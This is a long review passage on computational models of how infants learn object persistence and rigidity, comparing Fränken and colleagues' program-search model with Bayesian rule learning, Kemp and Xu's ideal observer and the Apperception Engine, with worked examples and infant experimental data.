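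The language permits any combination of primitives whose types match, so a program can add 3 to a number but not to a bitmask. No primitive encodes occlusion or persistence, although one operation shifts a whole shape at once, which suits rigid motion. Programs can be any length, so there are infinitely many, and the model needs ways to rank and search them.

### Ranking and searching, from rule learning

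The methods for both go back to *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008), which modelled how people learn categories from examples. One of its test cases has nine objects, each with four features that can be 0 or 1. Five belong to the category and four do not. The rule "feature 1 is 0" sorts seven of the nine correctly. A longer rule, "features 1 and 3 are both 0, or features 2 and 4 are both 0", sorts all nine correctly. The learner has to decide whether sorting two more objects correctly justifies the longer rule.

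The prior comes from a probabilistic grammar, which assigns a probability to each step in building a rule, as in Mollica and Piantadosi's later model of kinship words. Goodman and colleagues averaged over all possible values of these probabilities instead of choosing them by hand. Their formula gives the short rule a prior of 1 in 288 and the long rule a prior of about 1 in 17 million. (They print half this value for the short rule, apparently by mistake.) The averaging also favours rules that reuse a feature. If the long rule used feature 1 twice and never used feature 2, its prior would be nearly three times higher.

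The likelihood falls exponentially with the number of examples that a rule gets wrong:

P(data | rule) ∝ e^(−b × errors)

Goodman and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that each example has probability e^(−b) of being an outlier that the learner should ignore. If the rule gets an example right, the example may or may not be an outlier, and these two probabilities add up to 1, so the likelihood doesn't change. If the rule gets it wrong, the example must be an outlier, which multiplies the likelihood by e^(−b).

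The parameter b therefore sets how heavily an error counts against a rule, and changing it can change which rule is most probable, even when the nine examples stay the same. With b at 1, each example has a 37% chance of being an outlier, and the two most probable rules, each with a single feature, had posteriors of 23%. With b at 6, outliers are rare, and the long rule overtook them, with a posterior of 5.9% against 2.7% for each of the best short rules. Multiplying b by N has the same effect as showing the learner the whole set of examples N times.

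Fränken and colleagues say only that they assume "a standard exponential loss function". This probably means that they use the same formula and count wrong cells as errors.

For the search, they use Goodman and colleagues' version of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling, which explores programs by taking random steps from one to another. At each step, the sampler picks a random point in the structure of the current program, deletes everything below that point and grows a replacement from the grammar. It might turn "move right by 1" into "move right by 3" by regrowing only the number, or it might regrow the whole program from the top. Apart from corrections for program size and for the way it generates proposals, it then accepts the new program with probability

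min(1, posterior of new program ÷ posterior of current program)

The sampler always accepts a better program. It sometimes accepts a worse one too, which lets it leave a program that is better than similar programs but not the best overall. If it runs long enough, it visits each program in proportion to its posterior probability.

How long the search must run depends on the length of the program it needs to find. Goodman and colleagues used 30,000 steps per run, while Fränken and colleagues' learning curves flatten at around 1,000 steps, probably because their target programs contain only a few operations. In *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues describe a list-sorting program with 32 function calls that a brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find. Their system shortens the search by adding useful fragments of code to its own library, which reduces the program to five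 calls, and by training a neural network to guide the search towards promising candidates. It then finds the program in less than ten minutes.

Fränken and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration, but their model has a fixed set of primitives and no network to guide its search. Newer systems can also get candidate programs from language models, as *Schema* (2026) explains. The system in *Schema* tests each revised program by replaying all its past observations, to check that the repair has not broken what it had already learned.

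### The same method applied to language

Yang and Piantadosi (2022) applied the approach to grammar in *One model for the learning of language*, before it was used to model object perception. They gave a learner strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, in which every a needs a matching b, much as every "if" in a sentence may need a "then". The learner's primitives could join and split strings, flip weighted coins and let a program call itself. When it succeeded, it usually needed little data, often fewer than ten strings. For strings with equal runs of a, b and c, it was almost perfect after about ten strings, while a learner that only memorised strings would need about 100,000. It had difficulty with other patterns, such as strings that contain equal numbers of the three letters in any order.

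Yang and Piantadosi found that the likelihood has to give credit for partial success. Under an all-or-nothing score, a program that gets every letter of a string right except the last scores the same as a useless one, so the score can't guide the search toward a better program. Their likelihood scores such a program between a perfect one and a bad one. Counting wrong cells also gives partial credit for bitmasks. If a block two cells wide moves one cell to the right, a program that moves it two cells to the right makes two errors, and one that moves it one cell to the left makes four.

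Like Mollica and Piantadosi, they do not claim that people search the way their model does. Its runs lasted between one minute and seven days. By the same reasoning, the 1,000 samples in the object model do not indicate how long an infant would take.

Elliot Murphy and Evelina Leivada objected that the language model learned "strings, not structures". Piantadosi and Yang answered in *Reply to Murphy and Leivada* (2022) that the model uses strings to infer the structured process that generates them, and that it could not generalise as it does without structure. In *Reply to Kodner et al* (2022), they rejected the description of their model as converting its hypotheses into grammars, since it compares programs and can learn patterns that such grammars cannot express.

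The dispute with Murphy and Leivada has a parallel in object perception. Yang and Piantadosi's test checks whether a program produces the right strings, and a program that predicts every bitmask correctly passes the equivalent test for objects. A critic could still say that such a program represents a pattern of cells rather than an object. The strongest reply is that the program also predicts cells that nobody can see.

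Fränken and colleagues describe the method as domain-general, and its history supports that description mainly for the prior, the likelihood and the search. Mollica and Piantadosi also kept the default assumptions of rule learning in their model of kinship words, and did not design it to reproduce children's mistakes. The primitives, however, change with the subject. The category learner has features, the language learner has operations on strings, and the object learner has operations that shift shapes across a grid.

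### Filling in gaps and explaining what is left

The object model adds a final step that uses the programs it has found to improve its description of the scene. One way it does this is imputation, which replaces missing observations with a program's predictions. When a block passes behind a screen, some cells of its bitmask are missing. The model uses the program "move right by 1" to predict where the block should be and fills in the missing cells. It can then use the completed frame to predict the next one. Fränken and colleagues argue that a movement program reaches its maximum likelihood if it keeps representing the object while the screen hides it.

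The other way is to search the residuals, the parts of the data that the best program fails to explain. Suppose a bitmask contains a moving block and a stationary one. "Move right by 1" explains the moving block but leaves the stationary one unexplained in every frame. A new search on the leftover cells finds "stay still", so the scene now needs two programs. The model can use this to count objects, treating parts that share a rule of motion as one object and parts that need different rules as separate objects.

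Evans (2020) tested filling in missing data as a separate task, using a different program-learning system called the Apperception Engine. The system had to recover missing sensor readings, predict later ones and reconstruct earlier ones, and its tests included objects that were sometimes hidden. In Fränken and colleagues' model, filling in missing data is part of learning, so the rule for what counts as missing can affect which program the model selects.

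### A worked example with a visible object

The following example is invented and does not come from Fränken and colleagues' paper. A row has 12 cells. An object two cells wide starts on cells 1 and 2 and moves one cell to the right per frame, reaching cells 10 and 11 in the tenth frame. A program's likelihood is exp(−errors), the formula above with b set to 1, where errors is the number of cells the program gets wrong.

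The programs "stay still" and "move right by 1" each make nine predictions, one for every frame after the first, using the frame before it. "Stay still" always predicts a one in the cell the object has just left and a zero in the cell it has just entered. It therefore makes two errors per prediction, or 18 in all, while "move right by 1" makes none.

Now suppose that the prior favours "stay still" by ten to one, because it is shorter. The posterior odds are

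P(move | data) ÷ P(stay | data) = (1/10) × e^18 ≈ 6.6 million

After two frames, the shorter program, "stay still", is slightly ahead, because the prior favours it by a factor of 10 and the data favour "move right by 1" by a factor of only e², or about 7.4. After three frames, "move right by 1" leads by more than five to one. This kind of learner needs very little data because every frame tests several cells and the penalties for errors multiply.

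### The same object behind a screen

Now suppose a screen hides cells 6 and 7 from the learner, while the object moves as before. Two programs can explain the frames in which the object goes out of sight. "Keep moving" shifts the object by one cell per frame whether or not the screen hides it. "Move and delete" also shifts it, but removes any part that enters the hidden cells. The model's primitives could express "move and delete" as the intersection of the moved object with the complement of the screen, if a program can refer to the screen's bitmask.

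This time, each program starts from the first frame and runs forward on its own predictions. Both are correct for the first four frames, then give the following results.

| Frame | Cells the object occupies | Cells in which it is visible | "Keep moving" predicts | "Move and delete" predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 6 | 5 | 5, 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6, 7 | none | 6, 7 | none |
| 7 | 7, 8 | 8 | 7, 8 | none |
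| 8 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 | 8, 9 | none |
| 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 9, 10 | none |
| 10 | 10, 11 | 10, 11 | 10, 11 | none |

Once "move and delete" has removed the object, it has nothing left to move, so it misses one visible cell in frame 7 and two in each of the last three frames, for a total of seven errors. The score for "keep moving" depends on how the learner treats the cells behind the screen. If it treats them as empty, the program makes four errors by predicting an object there. If it treats them as missing data, those predictions aren't scored and the program makes no errors.

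Suppose instead the object goes behind the screen and never comes out. "Move and delete" is now right in every frame, while "keep moving" predicts the object in seven visible cells that stay empty.

| Event | Program | Errors if hidden cells count as empty | Errors if hidden cells count as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object reappears | Keep moving | 4 | 0 |
| Object reappears | Move and delete | 7 | 7 |
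| Object never reappears | Keep moving | 11 | 7 |
| Object never reappears | Move and delete | 0 | 0 |

If hidden cells count as empty, the likelihood favours "keep moving" by about 20 to 1 when the object reappears, and "move and delete" by about 60,000 to 1 when it does not. If hidden cells count as missing, both ratios are about 1,100 to 1. "Keep moving" is the shorter program, but when the object does not reappear, a tenfold advantage in the prior would not outweigh the likelihood under either treatment of hidden cells. The evidence for a hidden object comes from its reappearance. This agrees with Fränken and colleagues' finding that their model learned less well from a scene in which the object stayed out of sight.

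A vanished object may still exist, because it might have stopped behind the screen. If hidden cells count as missing, a program in which the object moves to cells 6 and 7 and stays there also makes no errors, and only the prior can distinguish it from "move and delete". The model's primitives include no "if", so a program that moves an object for several frames and then stops it would have to be roundabout, which would lower its prior.

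If hidden cells count as missing, the two programs have equal likelihoods through frame 6, and frame 7 provides the first evidence for the hidden object. If hidden cells count as empty, "keep moving" has the lower likelihood until frame 9. But the model receives all ten frames, so it can use later frames to fill in the object in frame 6. An infant watching frame 6 has seen only the frames so far, so its expectations must come from a prior preference or from objects that reappeared on other occasions.

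Filling in is also essential to the result. Suppose the learner predicted each frame from only the visible cells of the previous frame, as in the first example. Frame 6 shows no object, so neither program could predict the object's return in frame 7, and both would miss a cell again in frame 8. The programs would tie at two errors each if hidden cells counted as missing, but if hidden cells counted as empty, "move and delete" would make two errors and the other program four. A learner gains from representing a hidden object only if it carries that object forward from frame to frame.

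### Settings that the paper leaves open

Fränken and colleagues do not explain how their model tells a hidden cell from an empty one, and the bitmasks alone do not contain this information. Every cell has a single code, so a cell with the screen's code has a zero in the object's bitmask whether or not the object is behind it. A background cell also has a zero, but there the zero means the object is absent. To treat the two differently, the model needs information that the screen is in front and can hide things. This could come from a learned rule or from the modeller, and in the example it changes the odds from 20:1 to 1,100:1.

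They also give no value for the loss parameter b. In the example with the visible object, "move right by 1" overcomes its tenfold disadvantage within ten frames only if b is above about 0.13. If b were 0.1, the 18 errors would multiply the odds by e^1.8, or about 6, and the learner would still prefer "stay still" after watching the object cross almost the whole row. It would need 13 frames to switch. Any claim that the model learns from a few frames therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty for each error.

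Fränken and colleagues also don't report the grammar's weights, or say whether they fixed the weights or averaged over them as Goodman and colleagues did. This hardly matters for a visible object when b is 1, because the prior would have to favour "stay still" by more than 65 million to one to change the outcome. It matters much more when the object is hidden, because several programs can then fit the visible cells equally well.

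Other omissions make the model harder to reproduce. Fränken and colleagues do not report the size of the grid or the codebook. The recipe makes a bitmask for every code, which would include the background, and they do not explain how the model excludes that bitmask. They say the "move" operation can "roll" a bitmask. In common programming tools, whatever rolls off one edge of a grid reappears at the opposite edge, and they do not say whether their version does this. If it does, the model would predict that an object leaving the picture on the right returns on the left, and would have to treat its absence there as an error.

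## Results in eight simulated scenes

Fränken and colleagues tested their model on eight micro-worlds, short simulated scenes modelled on developmental experiments. Each scene has ten images, and they ran the program search 100 times per scene. In the programs below, "move x" shifts a shape sideways, "move y" shifts it vertically and "const" leaves it unchanged.

| Scene | What happens | What the model finds |
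|---|---|---|
| Simple movement | A block moves steadily from left to right | (λ (move x n)) |
| Melting | A block shrinks vertically | (λ (intersection (move y (neg n)) (const))) |
| Reappearance | A block passes behind a screen and comes out again | (λ (move x n)), which also fills in the hidden block |
| Disappearance | A block passes behind a screen and does not come out | A plausible rule is harder to find |
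| Both blocks move | A small and a large block move together | One rule, so one object |
| Small block moves | The large block stays still | (λ (move x n)) and (λ (const)), so two objects |
| Large block moves | The small block stays still | The same two rules, so two objects |
| Covered object | A plank moves across the scene and covers an object | A rule for the object, presumably (λ (const)), but none for the plank |

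For each scene, Fränken and colleagues give one or more target programs and plot how well the model's final programs fit the images as the random search takes more steps, called samples. They measure fit by log-likelihood, which falls as a program gets more cells wrong, and average it over the 100 runs. The curves level off at about 1,000 samples. The results are weaker for the block that never reappears than for the other scenes.

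### What the learning curves measure

The learning curve plots performance against how much computing the model has done, with the data fixed at ten images. Learning curves usually plot performance against the amount of data. The evidence that the model learns from little data is therefore that ten images are enough, and the curve shows only how long the search takes. Fränken and colleagues do not vary the number of images, so their results don't show whether three would be enough for the moving block, or whether twenty would help with the one that disappears. The encoder was also trained separately on an unknown number of other images, and nobody can convert the 1,000 samples into an infant's time.

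The vertical axis is also limited because log-likelihood leaves out the prior. A long program tailored to these ten images could score as well as the short target program. The search favours short programs, so it probably does not end on one like that, but the curve is not enough to confirm this. A test on an eleventh image would help, but the paper does not include one.

The average also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. In the previous section's example of an object crossing a row of cells, "stay still" made 18 errors and "move right by 1" made none. If 10 runs out of 100 ended on "stay still" and the rest on "move right by 1", the average would be 1.8 errors. It would be about the same if every run ended on a program that made two errors. Fränken and colleagues do not report how many runs reached the target program, which would distinguish these cases.

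### The melting block

The melting scene shows that the learner can represent an object that changes shape. If a block is three cells wide and loses one row per image, the program "stay still" gets three cells wrong in each of nine predictions, or 27 in all. With the error penalty *b* set to 1, the data then favour the melting program by e^27, or about 500 billion to one, which far outweighs its greater length.

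A learner needs this flexibility because some objects, such as ice cubes, do melt. But the result makes it harder to say that the model has learned rigidity, which is an expectation about objects in general, including ones the learner has not seen. The model finds a movement rule for a block that moves and a melting rule for a block that melts, and neither rule determines its prediction for a third block. Before seeing any images of that block, it would favour rigid movement over melting because the movement program is shorter. That preference comes from the primitives and the prior, so the model has it before it sees the first scene.

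Fränken and colleagues describe independent runs and mention no step that transfers what the model learned in one scene to the next. Infants, however, seem to apply their expectations to boxes, trucks and carrots alike. To learn a general expectation from experience, the model would have to change its prior over programs after seeing several scenes. The causal learner built by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum did something similar across 50 causal systems. The eight scenes show that a program learner can find a rule for each object it watches. That isn't enough to support the claim that infants learn persistence and rigidity this way, because those expectations are about all objects.

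### Finding a rule and being surprised

The result for the reappearing block is the best evidence about persistence because it concerns cells hidden from the model. Fränken and colleagues plot the probability that the block occupies each cell in the fifth image, where the screen hides the block. They say this result and the weaker curve for the disappearing block are consistent with infants' surprise when objects suddenly vanish or reappear.

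This comparison is loose because infants are surprised when an event conflicts with what they expected beforehand, whereas the learning curve measures how well a program fits after the search has used all ten images. A melting block breaks the expectation of rigidity, much as a vanishing block breaks the expectation of persistence, yet the model finds a program that fits the melting scene. If surprise were measured by poor fit, melting would not count as surprising. The curve for the disappearing block may also be weak because a program that removes the block is longer and takes more steps to find.

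A direct measure of surprise would ask how improbable each new image is, given only the images before it:

surprise at image *t* = −ln P(image *t* | images 1 to *t* − 1)

The learner averages the probability over all the remaining programs, weighting each by its posterior. In the previous section's example with a screen, suppose that hidden cells count as missing data and that the prior favours "keep moving" over "move and delete" by ten to one. No earlier image distinguishes the two programs, so the learner would consider the disappearance about a tenth as probable as the reappearance, and its greater surprise at the disappearance would come entirely from the prior.

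Researchers can measure surprise in machine learners. In *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023) report signs of surprise in a neural network shown objects behaving implausibly.

The scene with the plank raises a similar problem. Fränken and colleagues use it to illustrate unchangeableness, the idea that an object keeps its properties while something covers it. But they have no matching scene in which the object looks different after the plank has passed, so the result shows only that the model can find a rule for an object that does not change. They also leave the plank's motion out of the model. An infant watching this scene would have to work out that the plank is in front of the object, which is much of what makes occlusion hard to understand.

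### One program, one object

The three block scenes test rigidity through the number of objects, which equals the number of separate programs the model needs. The average counts over many runs stabilize at around 1,000 samples.

Fränken and colleagues write that the model interprets these scenes "similar to how infants do", and cite two infant studies whose displays differ from the simulated ones. Kestenbaum, Termine and Spelke (1987) used stationary objects, whereas at least one block moves in every simulated scene. Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989), in *Object Perception in Infancy*, placed a small block on top of a larger one and moved them either together or in opposite directions. In the simulated two-object scenes, one block always stays still.

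An earlier study that they do not cite comes closer. In *Object Perception and Object-Directed Reaching in Infancy*, von Hofsten and Spelke (1985) placed a small block in front of a larger one, within reach of five-month-olds. Infants who see two objects should reach for the small one because it is nearer, while those who see a single object should grasp its outer edges, which mostly belong to the large block. The table gives the small block's share of all touches in each condition, calculated from the published totals.

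| Infants | Blocks moving or resting together | One block moving against the other |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 43% (both blocks move) | 61% (only the small block moves) |
| 8 | 35% (only the background moves) | 54% (the large block and background move) |
| 7 | 40% (nothing moves) | 73% (the large block and background move) |

All 23 infants reached proportionally more for the small block when one block moved against the other. They did so even when the small block was the only thing at rest, so they were not just reaching for whatever moved. In the 1989 study, 14 of 16 infants also shifted toward the small block when stacked blocks moved in opposite directions. The model's answers of one, two and two therefore agree with the infants' behavior, although neither study matches the simulated scenes in both the arrangement of the blocks and their motion.

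Agreement on these three scenes is weak evidence for program search, however, because a much simpler rule, that touching surfaces belong together unless they move differently, also gives counts of one, two and two. In *An ideal observer model of infant object perception*, Kemp and Xu ran a second version of their model without its preference for smooth motion. This version inferred a single object even when the blocks moved in opposite directions, so they could attribute the correct answer to that preference. Fränken and colleagues do not compare their model with any other learner, so they cannot show which part of it produces the counts.

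The counting rule gives the wrong answer for another display in the 1989 study. Spelke and colleagues habituated 16 infants aged 12 to 18 weeks to the blocks with a visible two-centimetre gap between them. The blocks moved together on some trials and in opposite directions on others. The infants then saw the same blocks touching. Thirteen of the 16 looked longer when the touching blocks moved together than when they moved in opposite directions, and the median looking times were 26.5 and 16.5 seconds.

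This preference makes sense if the infants had seen two objects all along, because only the touching blocks that moved together would then have looked like a new, single object. If the infants had followed the model's rule, they would have counted one object whenever the separated blocks moved together and two whenever they moved apart. Both counts would have been familiar by the time of the test, so the infants would have had no reason to prefer either display.

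The rule also has trouble with stationary scenes. "Stay still" covers two motionless blocks with a gap between them, and also the table they stand on. Yet when Spelke and colleagues showed motionless blocks to infants of five to six months, 12 of 16 reached proportionally more for the small block when there was a gap than when the blocks touched. This suggests that the gap led them to treat the small block as a separate object.

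The rule fits infants' responses better when they cannot see the gap directly. Von Hofsten and Spelke also separated their blocks in depth, so that one still appeared in front of the other. Infants then seemed to treat blocks that moved together as a single unit. This fits the experiments with a partly hidden rod. Infants seem to group surfaces that move together when the join is hidden, but not when they can see a gap.

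A modeller could fix the counting rule by requiring each object to be a connected region. That would bring the model closer to infants, but the requirement is very close to Spelke's principle of cohesion, the kind of knowledge about objects that the model is supposed to do without. It is an open question whether a general learner could find this requirement itself. The eight scenes do not test this, because the blocks always touch.

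### What a quantitative test would need

Fränken and colleagues do not fit the model to looking times or use it to predict ages. To test the model against infants, researchers would have to run it on the displays that infants saw, including the repeated trials before the test, and calculate its surprise at each image.

Researchers would then need a rule that converts surprise into looking time. More surprise may not always mean a longer look, because infants sometimes look away soonest from events that are either very predictable or very surprising. Researchers could fit the rule to one set of experiments and use it to predict the results of another. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* is a useful precedent. In that study, researchers varied how long people saw a stimulus, tested several kinds of new stimulus, and used a Bayesian model to compare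 age groups. The model's noise parameter was higher for infants than for adults.

Matching infants' failures would be the hardest test for the program learner. Bremner and colleagues found that four-month-olds saw a ball's path as continuous behind a narrow screen but not behind a wide one. The program learner may show a similar effect for a different reason. In the example with a row of 12 cells, if the screen is widened from two cells to five (cells 5 to 9), the object is visible for less time after it comes out. "Move and delete" then makes three errors instead of seven, and the odds in favour of the hidden object fall from about 1,100 to 1 to about 20 to 1. A few more frames would restore the odds, but four-month-olds still seemed to see a broken path after watching a small, steady ball pass behind the widest screen until they habituated.

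The test would also need rival learners that see the same images. One could group surfaces only by shared motion, another could start with persistence built in, and a third could memorise the images. If these did as well as the program learner, the program learner's success would not be evidence for program search. To predict the ages at which infants learn these principles, researchers would have to say what changes as infants grow, such as their memory or the amount they have seen, and measure it separately. If researchers could choose a different number of samples for each age, they could fit almost any improvement with age.

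As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this kind. The project page for Fränken and colleagues' model presents the 2023 conference paper and its stimuli but no code. The publication list of Bramley's laboratory in Edinburgh includes the paper but no later version. There also seems to be no independent replication, and anyone attempting one would first have to choose the settings the paper leaves open.

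## Models in which persistence and rigidity are stated in advance

The program learner has to find a rule for each scene. A modeller can instead write expectations about objects into a model and derive predictions from them. In 2008 Kemp and Xu built a model that starts with persistence and rigidity, and compared its predictions with infants' responses. About a decade later, researchers at DeepMind and Imperial College London built the Apperception Engine, which starts with persistence but does not represent shape, and tested it on puzzles.

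### Principles about particles and motion

Kemp and Xu call their model an ideal observer, meaning that it computes the conclusions that best follow from certain information and assumptions. They leave open how an infant's brain might reach the same conclusions. They change the assumptions to see which set leads to the answers infants give.

The model represents matter as particles. A velocity field gives the speed and direction of every particle at every moment, and five principles determine which fields are possible.

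| Principle | Requirement | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal continuity | A particle that exists at one time exists at all times | A ball that vanishes |
| Spatial continuity | Each particle follows an unbroken path | A ball that jumps across a gap |
| Exclusion | Two particles never occupy the same place at the same time | A car that passes through a box |
| Discreteness | Each particle belongs to exactly one object | Two blocks that share a corner |
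| Cohesion | An object's particles always fill one connected region | A plate that breaks in two and still counts as one object |

A further principle, independence, means that each object moves without regard to the others, as long as they all obey the five principles together.

Temporal continuity is a strict form of persistence, since no matter can appear or vanish. In the baseline, the simpler version of the model, the observer assumes only these principles. Impossible fields have a prior of zero, and all possible fields have the same prior. A block that glides across a table is therefore no more probable than one that wobbles like jelly along a zigzag path.

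The smoothness model adds a preference for gradual change. Kemp and Xu define two kinds of roughness. Spatial roughness is high when neighbouring particles in an object have different velocities, and temporal roughness is high when particles speed up, slow down or change direction:

R_space(t) = average over the object of (|∂v/∂x|² + |∂v/∂y|²)

R_time(t) = average over the object of |∂v/∂t|²

Here v is velocity, x and y are horizontal and vertical position, and t is time. Each term starting with ∂v is the rate at which velocity changes as one of these varies. The smoothness of a whole event is the total of both kinds of roughness over time, each with its own weight, and with a minus sign so that rougher events score lower:

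S = −λ_space ∫ R_space(t) dt − λ_time ∫ R_time(t) dt

The prior of a possible field is proportional to e^S. Kemp and Xu set λ_space to 10,000 and λ_time to 250 in all their simulations. With these weights, an average spatial roughness of 0.01 throughout an event divides the prior by e^100 (about 10^43), while the same amount of temporal roughness divides it by only e^2.5 (about 12).

This makes rigidity a matter of degree. Kemp and Xu want that flexibility because people and animals bend as they move, and infants can keep track of things that change shape. However, the formula does not measure rigidity exactly. An object that spins at ω radians per unit of time keeps its shape, but its spatial roughness is 2ω² because its parts move in different directions. The model therefore favors objects that slide without turning.

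### Counting stacked blocks

Kemp and Xu applied both versions to scenes in which a small block rests on a large one. The blocks stay still, move together or move in opposite directions. The observer receives the correct velocities and has to decide whether they belong to one object or two. Both hypotheses start with a probability of one half, so the answer depends on how large a share of its probability each one assigns to the observed motion:

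P(one | v) ÷ P(two | v) ≈ [f(v) ÷ total f of all one-object fields] ÷ [f(v_A, v_B) ÷ total f of all two-object fields]

In this formula, v_A and v_B are the motions of the upper and lower blocks. The quantity f is 1 for every possible field in the baseline model and e^S in the smoothness model.

For the baseline, the ratio is the number of possible two-object events divided by the number of possible one-object events. Kemp and Xu estimated these totals using objects with 5 shapes, 900 starting positions and 10 trajectories, which gives 45,000 combinations for one object and up to 45,000², or about two billion, for two. Any particular two-object event gets a much smaller share of the probability, so the baseline favours one object in all three scenes. This holds even when the blocks move in opposite directions, because they stay in contact and still fill one connected region.

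The smoothness model also favours one object when the blocks stay still or move together, since every particle then has the same velocity. When the blocks move in opposite directions, a single object would contain neighbouring particles with very different velocities, and the model heavily penalises this roughness. If there are two objects, the model measures roughness only within each one, so the jump in velocity at the join adds no penalty. The penalty for one object outweighs the advantage of having fewer objects, so the model favours two, as infants seem to.

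This result depends on how Kemp and Xu define cohesion. Their definition requires only that an object fill a connected region, whereas Spelke's already separates the sliding blocks. The simulation therefore shows that infants need a stronger constraint than connectedness, but a stricter form of cohesion would work as well as rigidity does.

Even the weaker version handles a display that the program learner's counting rule gets wrong. Two blocks with a visible gap between them cannot be one object under Kemp and Xu's principles, even if they move together, and infants of three to four months seem to treat them as two. Kemp and Xu did not simulate this display or the partly hidden rod. Their model might get the rod wrong, because it favors fewer objects and would probably join the ends of a stationary rod behind the block, whereas four-month-olds looked about equally at a complete rod and a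 broken one.

Kemp and Xu also discuss several results they did not simulate. Infants of three and a half months show surprise when a tall object disappears completely behind a short screen, and four-month-olds do so when a large object seems to pass through a small slot. In both cases, infants seem to expect the object not to shrink or squash like foam rubber. These experiments come closer than the stacked blocks to testing whether infants expect objects to keep their size, although any shrinking would happen out of sight.

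### The dispute over inertia

The preference for motion that is smooth over time resembles the principle of inertia, under which objects at rest stay at rest and moving objects keep moving in the same way. Spelke counts rigidity among the earliest principles but argues that infants acquire knowledge of inertia slowly and that this knowledge remains weak. Kemp and Xu find this counterintuitive because rigidity and inertia both express the idea that things tend to stay the same and to change gradually when they do change.

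Their main evidence comes from Baillargeon and DeVos's toy-car version of the truck-and-block experiment. Infants aged three and a half months were more surprised to see the car emerge from behind the screen when an obstacle had stood in its path than when the obstacle had stood beside the path.

Exclusion alone cannot explain this, because nobody sees what happens behind the screen. The car could have jumped over the obstacle, or the obstacle could have risen while the car passed underneath. Neither event breaks the five principles, so the baseline gives both the same prior as a car driving past an obstacle beside its path.

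To represent habituation, Kemp and Xu multiply the prior by a term that favours motions similar to the one infants have watched. The baseline still cannot distinguish the obstacle beside the path from the hopping obstacle, since the car takes its usual route in both cases. The smoothness model favours the obstacle beside the path, both before and after habituation, because the alternatives require sudden movements. Kemp and Xu tell the model which parts the screen hides, treat those parts as missing data, and consider only one or two probable ways of filling them in.

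The evidence that an understanding of inertia develops late comes largely from experiments that Spelke and colleagues published in 1994. In one, infants watched a block travel from one corner of an enclosure to another, partly out of sight. The block then set off from a different corner, and the experimenters revealed it either where a straight path would have taken it or in its old resting place. Infants aged 4 to 12 months were no more surprised by the old place than by the straight-path one, though the block would have had to change direction to get there.

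Kemp and Xu answer that the infants were already familiar with the old resting place. In their model, habituation favours that place, inertia favours the straight path, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The objection is a good one, since the rotating-screen experiment also confounds novelty with impossibility.

Kemp and Xu's answer to another experiment is less convincing. Both outcomes were equally similar to what infants had already seen. Eight-month-olds were surprised when the block violated inertia, as the model predicts, but four- and six-month-olds were not. Kemp and Xu point out that the block changed direction only once, a minor violation. They predict that four-month-olds would be surprised if the block could reach its old resting place only by winding around a barrier.

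Until four-month-olds pass such a test, their results count against the model, which uses the same weights for every age. The experiments with moving balls also count against it, since four-month-olds still saw a continuous path when the ball changed speed behind the screen. A smaller λ_time could fit both findings, because it would make a change of speed only slightly improbable while still penalising a hopping obstacle. But using a smaller λ_time would mean accepting much of Spelke's point that inertia is weak at this age.

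### How an observer might learn to expect rigid motion

Kemp and Xu suggest two ways learning could happen, but they do not simulate it. Experience could adjust the weights λ_space and λ_time, or a learner could start with the baseline and adopt the smoothness model once the evidence favoured it.

An invented example shows how quickly a learner could come to favour the smoothness model over the baseline. Suppose that one in ten of the motions the learner considers possible is rigid, so the baseline gives rigid motion a probability of 10%, and that the smoothness model gives it 90%. Each object that moves rigidly then multiplies the odds in favour of the smoothness model by nine, and each object that bends divides them by nine. Three objects that move rigidly would multiply the odds by 729.

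Kemp and Xu's learner would acquire an expectation about all objects, including ones it has not seen. Fränken and colleagues' model has no step for this, because it finds a separate rule for each scene. But Kemp and Xu's learner would begin with the baseline's principles, including that matter never vanishes and that objects are connected, so it could learn rigidity this way but not persistence. Kemp and Xu say it is not yet clear which principles could be learned.

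### A logic in which facts persist

The Apperception Engine searches for the smallest logical theory that accounts for a sequence of observations. In *Making sense of sensory input*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) use "apperception", a term Leibniz introduced, to mean combining sensory information into a coherent whole.

The engine receives observations as facts, such as "sensor a is on". A theory consists of a list of objects and their possible properties, starting facts, rules for how facts change, and constraints, such as "every sensor is either on or off, but not both". Applying the rules to the starting facts produces a complete history. The theory explains the observations if this history contains every observed fact. The history also fills in any missing readings.

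In one example, two sensors each repeat the pattern on, on, off, but out of step with each other. One theory gives each sensor its own hidden three-step cycle. Another adds an unobserved third sensor, arranges the three in a ring and passes each one's state to the next. The engine measures a theory's length by counting its starting facts and the terms in its rules. The theory with hidden cycles has a length of 16 and the one with the extra sensor has a length of 12, so the engine selects the second. Selecting for short theories can therefore favour hidden objects when they simplify the explanation of visible ones.

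The engine builds in persistence through a rule called the frame axiom, under which a fact remains true at the next step unless a new fact contradicts it. This keeps theories short, because their rules need to describe only changes. Kemp and Xu's preference for smooth motion also favours constancy, but it applies to an object's velocity, whereas the frame axiom keeps the object's position the same until a rule changes it.

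Theories must also satisfy four conditions of unity.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Spatial unity | At every step, a chain of relations connects each object to every other |
| Conceptual unity | Every property and relation appears in a constraint that limits which facts can be true together |
| Static unity | The facts at each step obey all the constraints and all the rules about a single moment |
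| Temporal unity | Rules of change link each step to the next |

Evans and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, any object that appears in one observation also appears at every step of the history. Suppose a ball is red at some point. Conceptual unity requires "red" to belong to a set of alternatives, such as red and blue, and every ball must have exactly one of them at each step. A rule can turn the ball blue, but no rule can leave it with no colour, so it can never drop out of the history. The engine therefore cannot learn persistence, because every theory in its search space already includes it. Evans and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and cite Spelke's work to support it.

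### Twenty puzzles with hidden objects

*Evaluating the Apperception Engine* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2020) tests the system on puzzles about occlusion. Each puzzle is a grid in which every object moves left or right along its own row, at its own speed, and re-enters at the opposite edge when it reaches the end. An "eye" below each column sees only the nearest object, which hides any others above it. The engine receives the positions of the visible objects and has to fill in those of the hidden ones.

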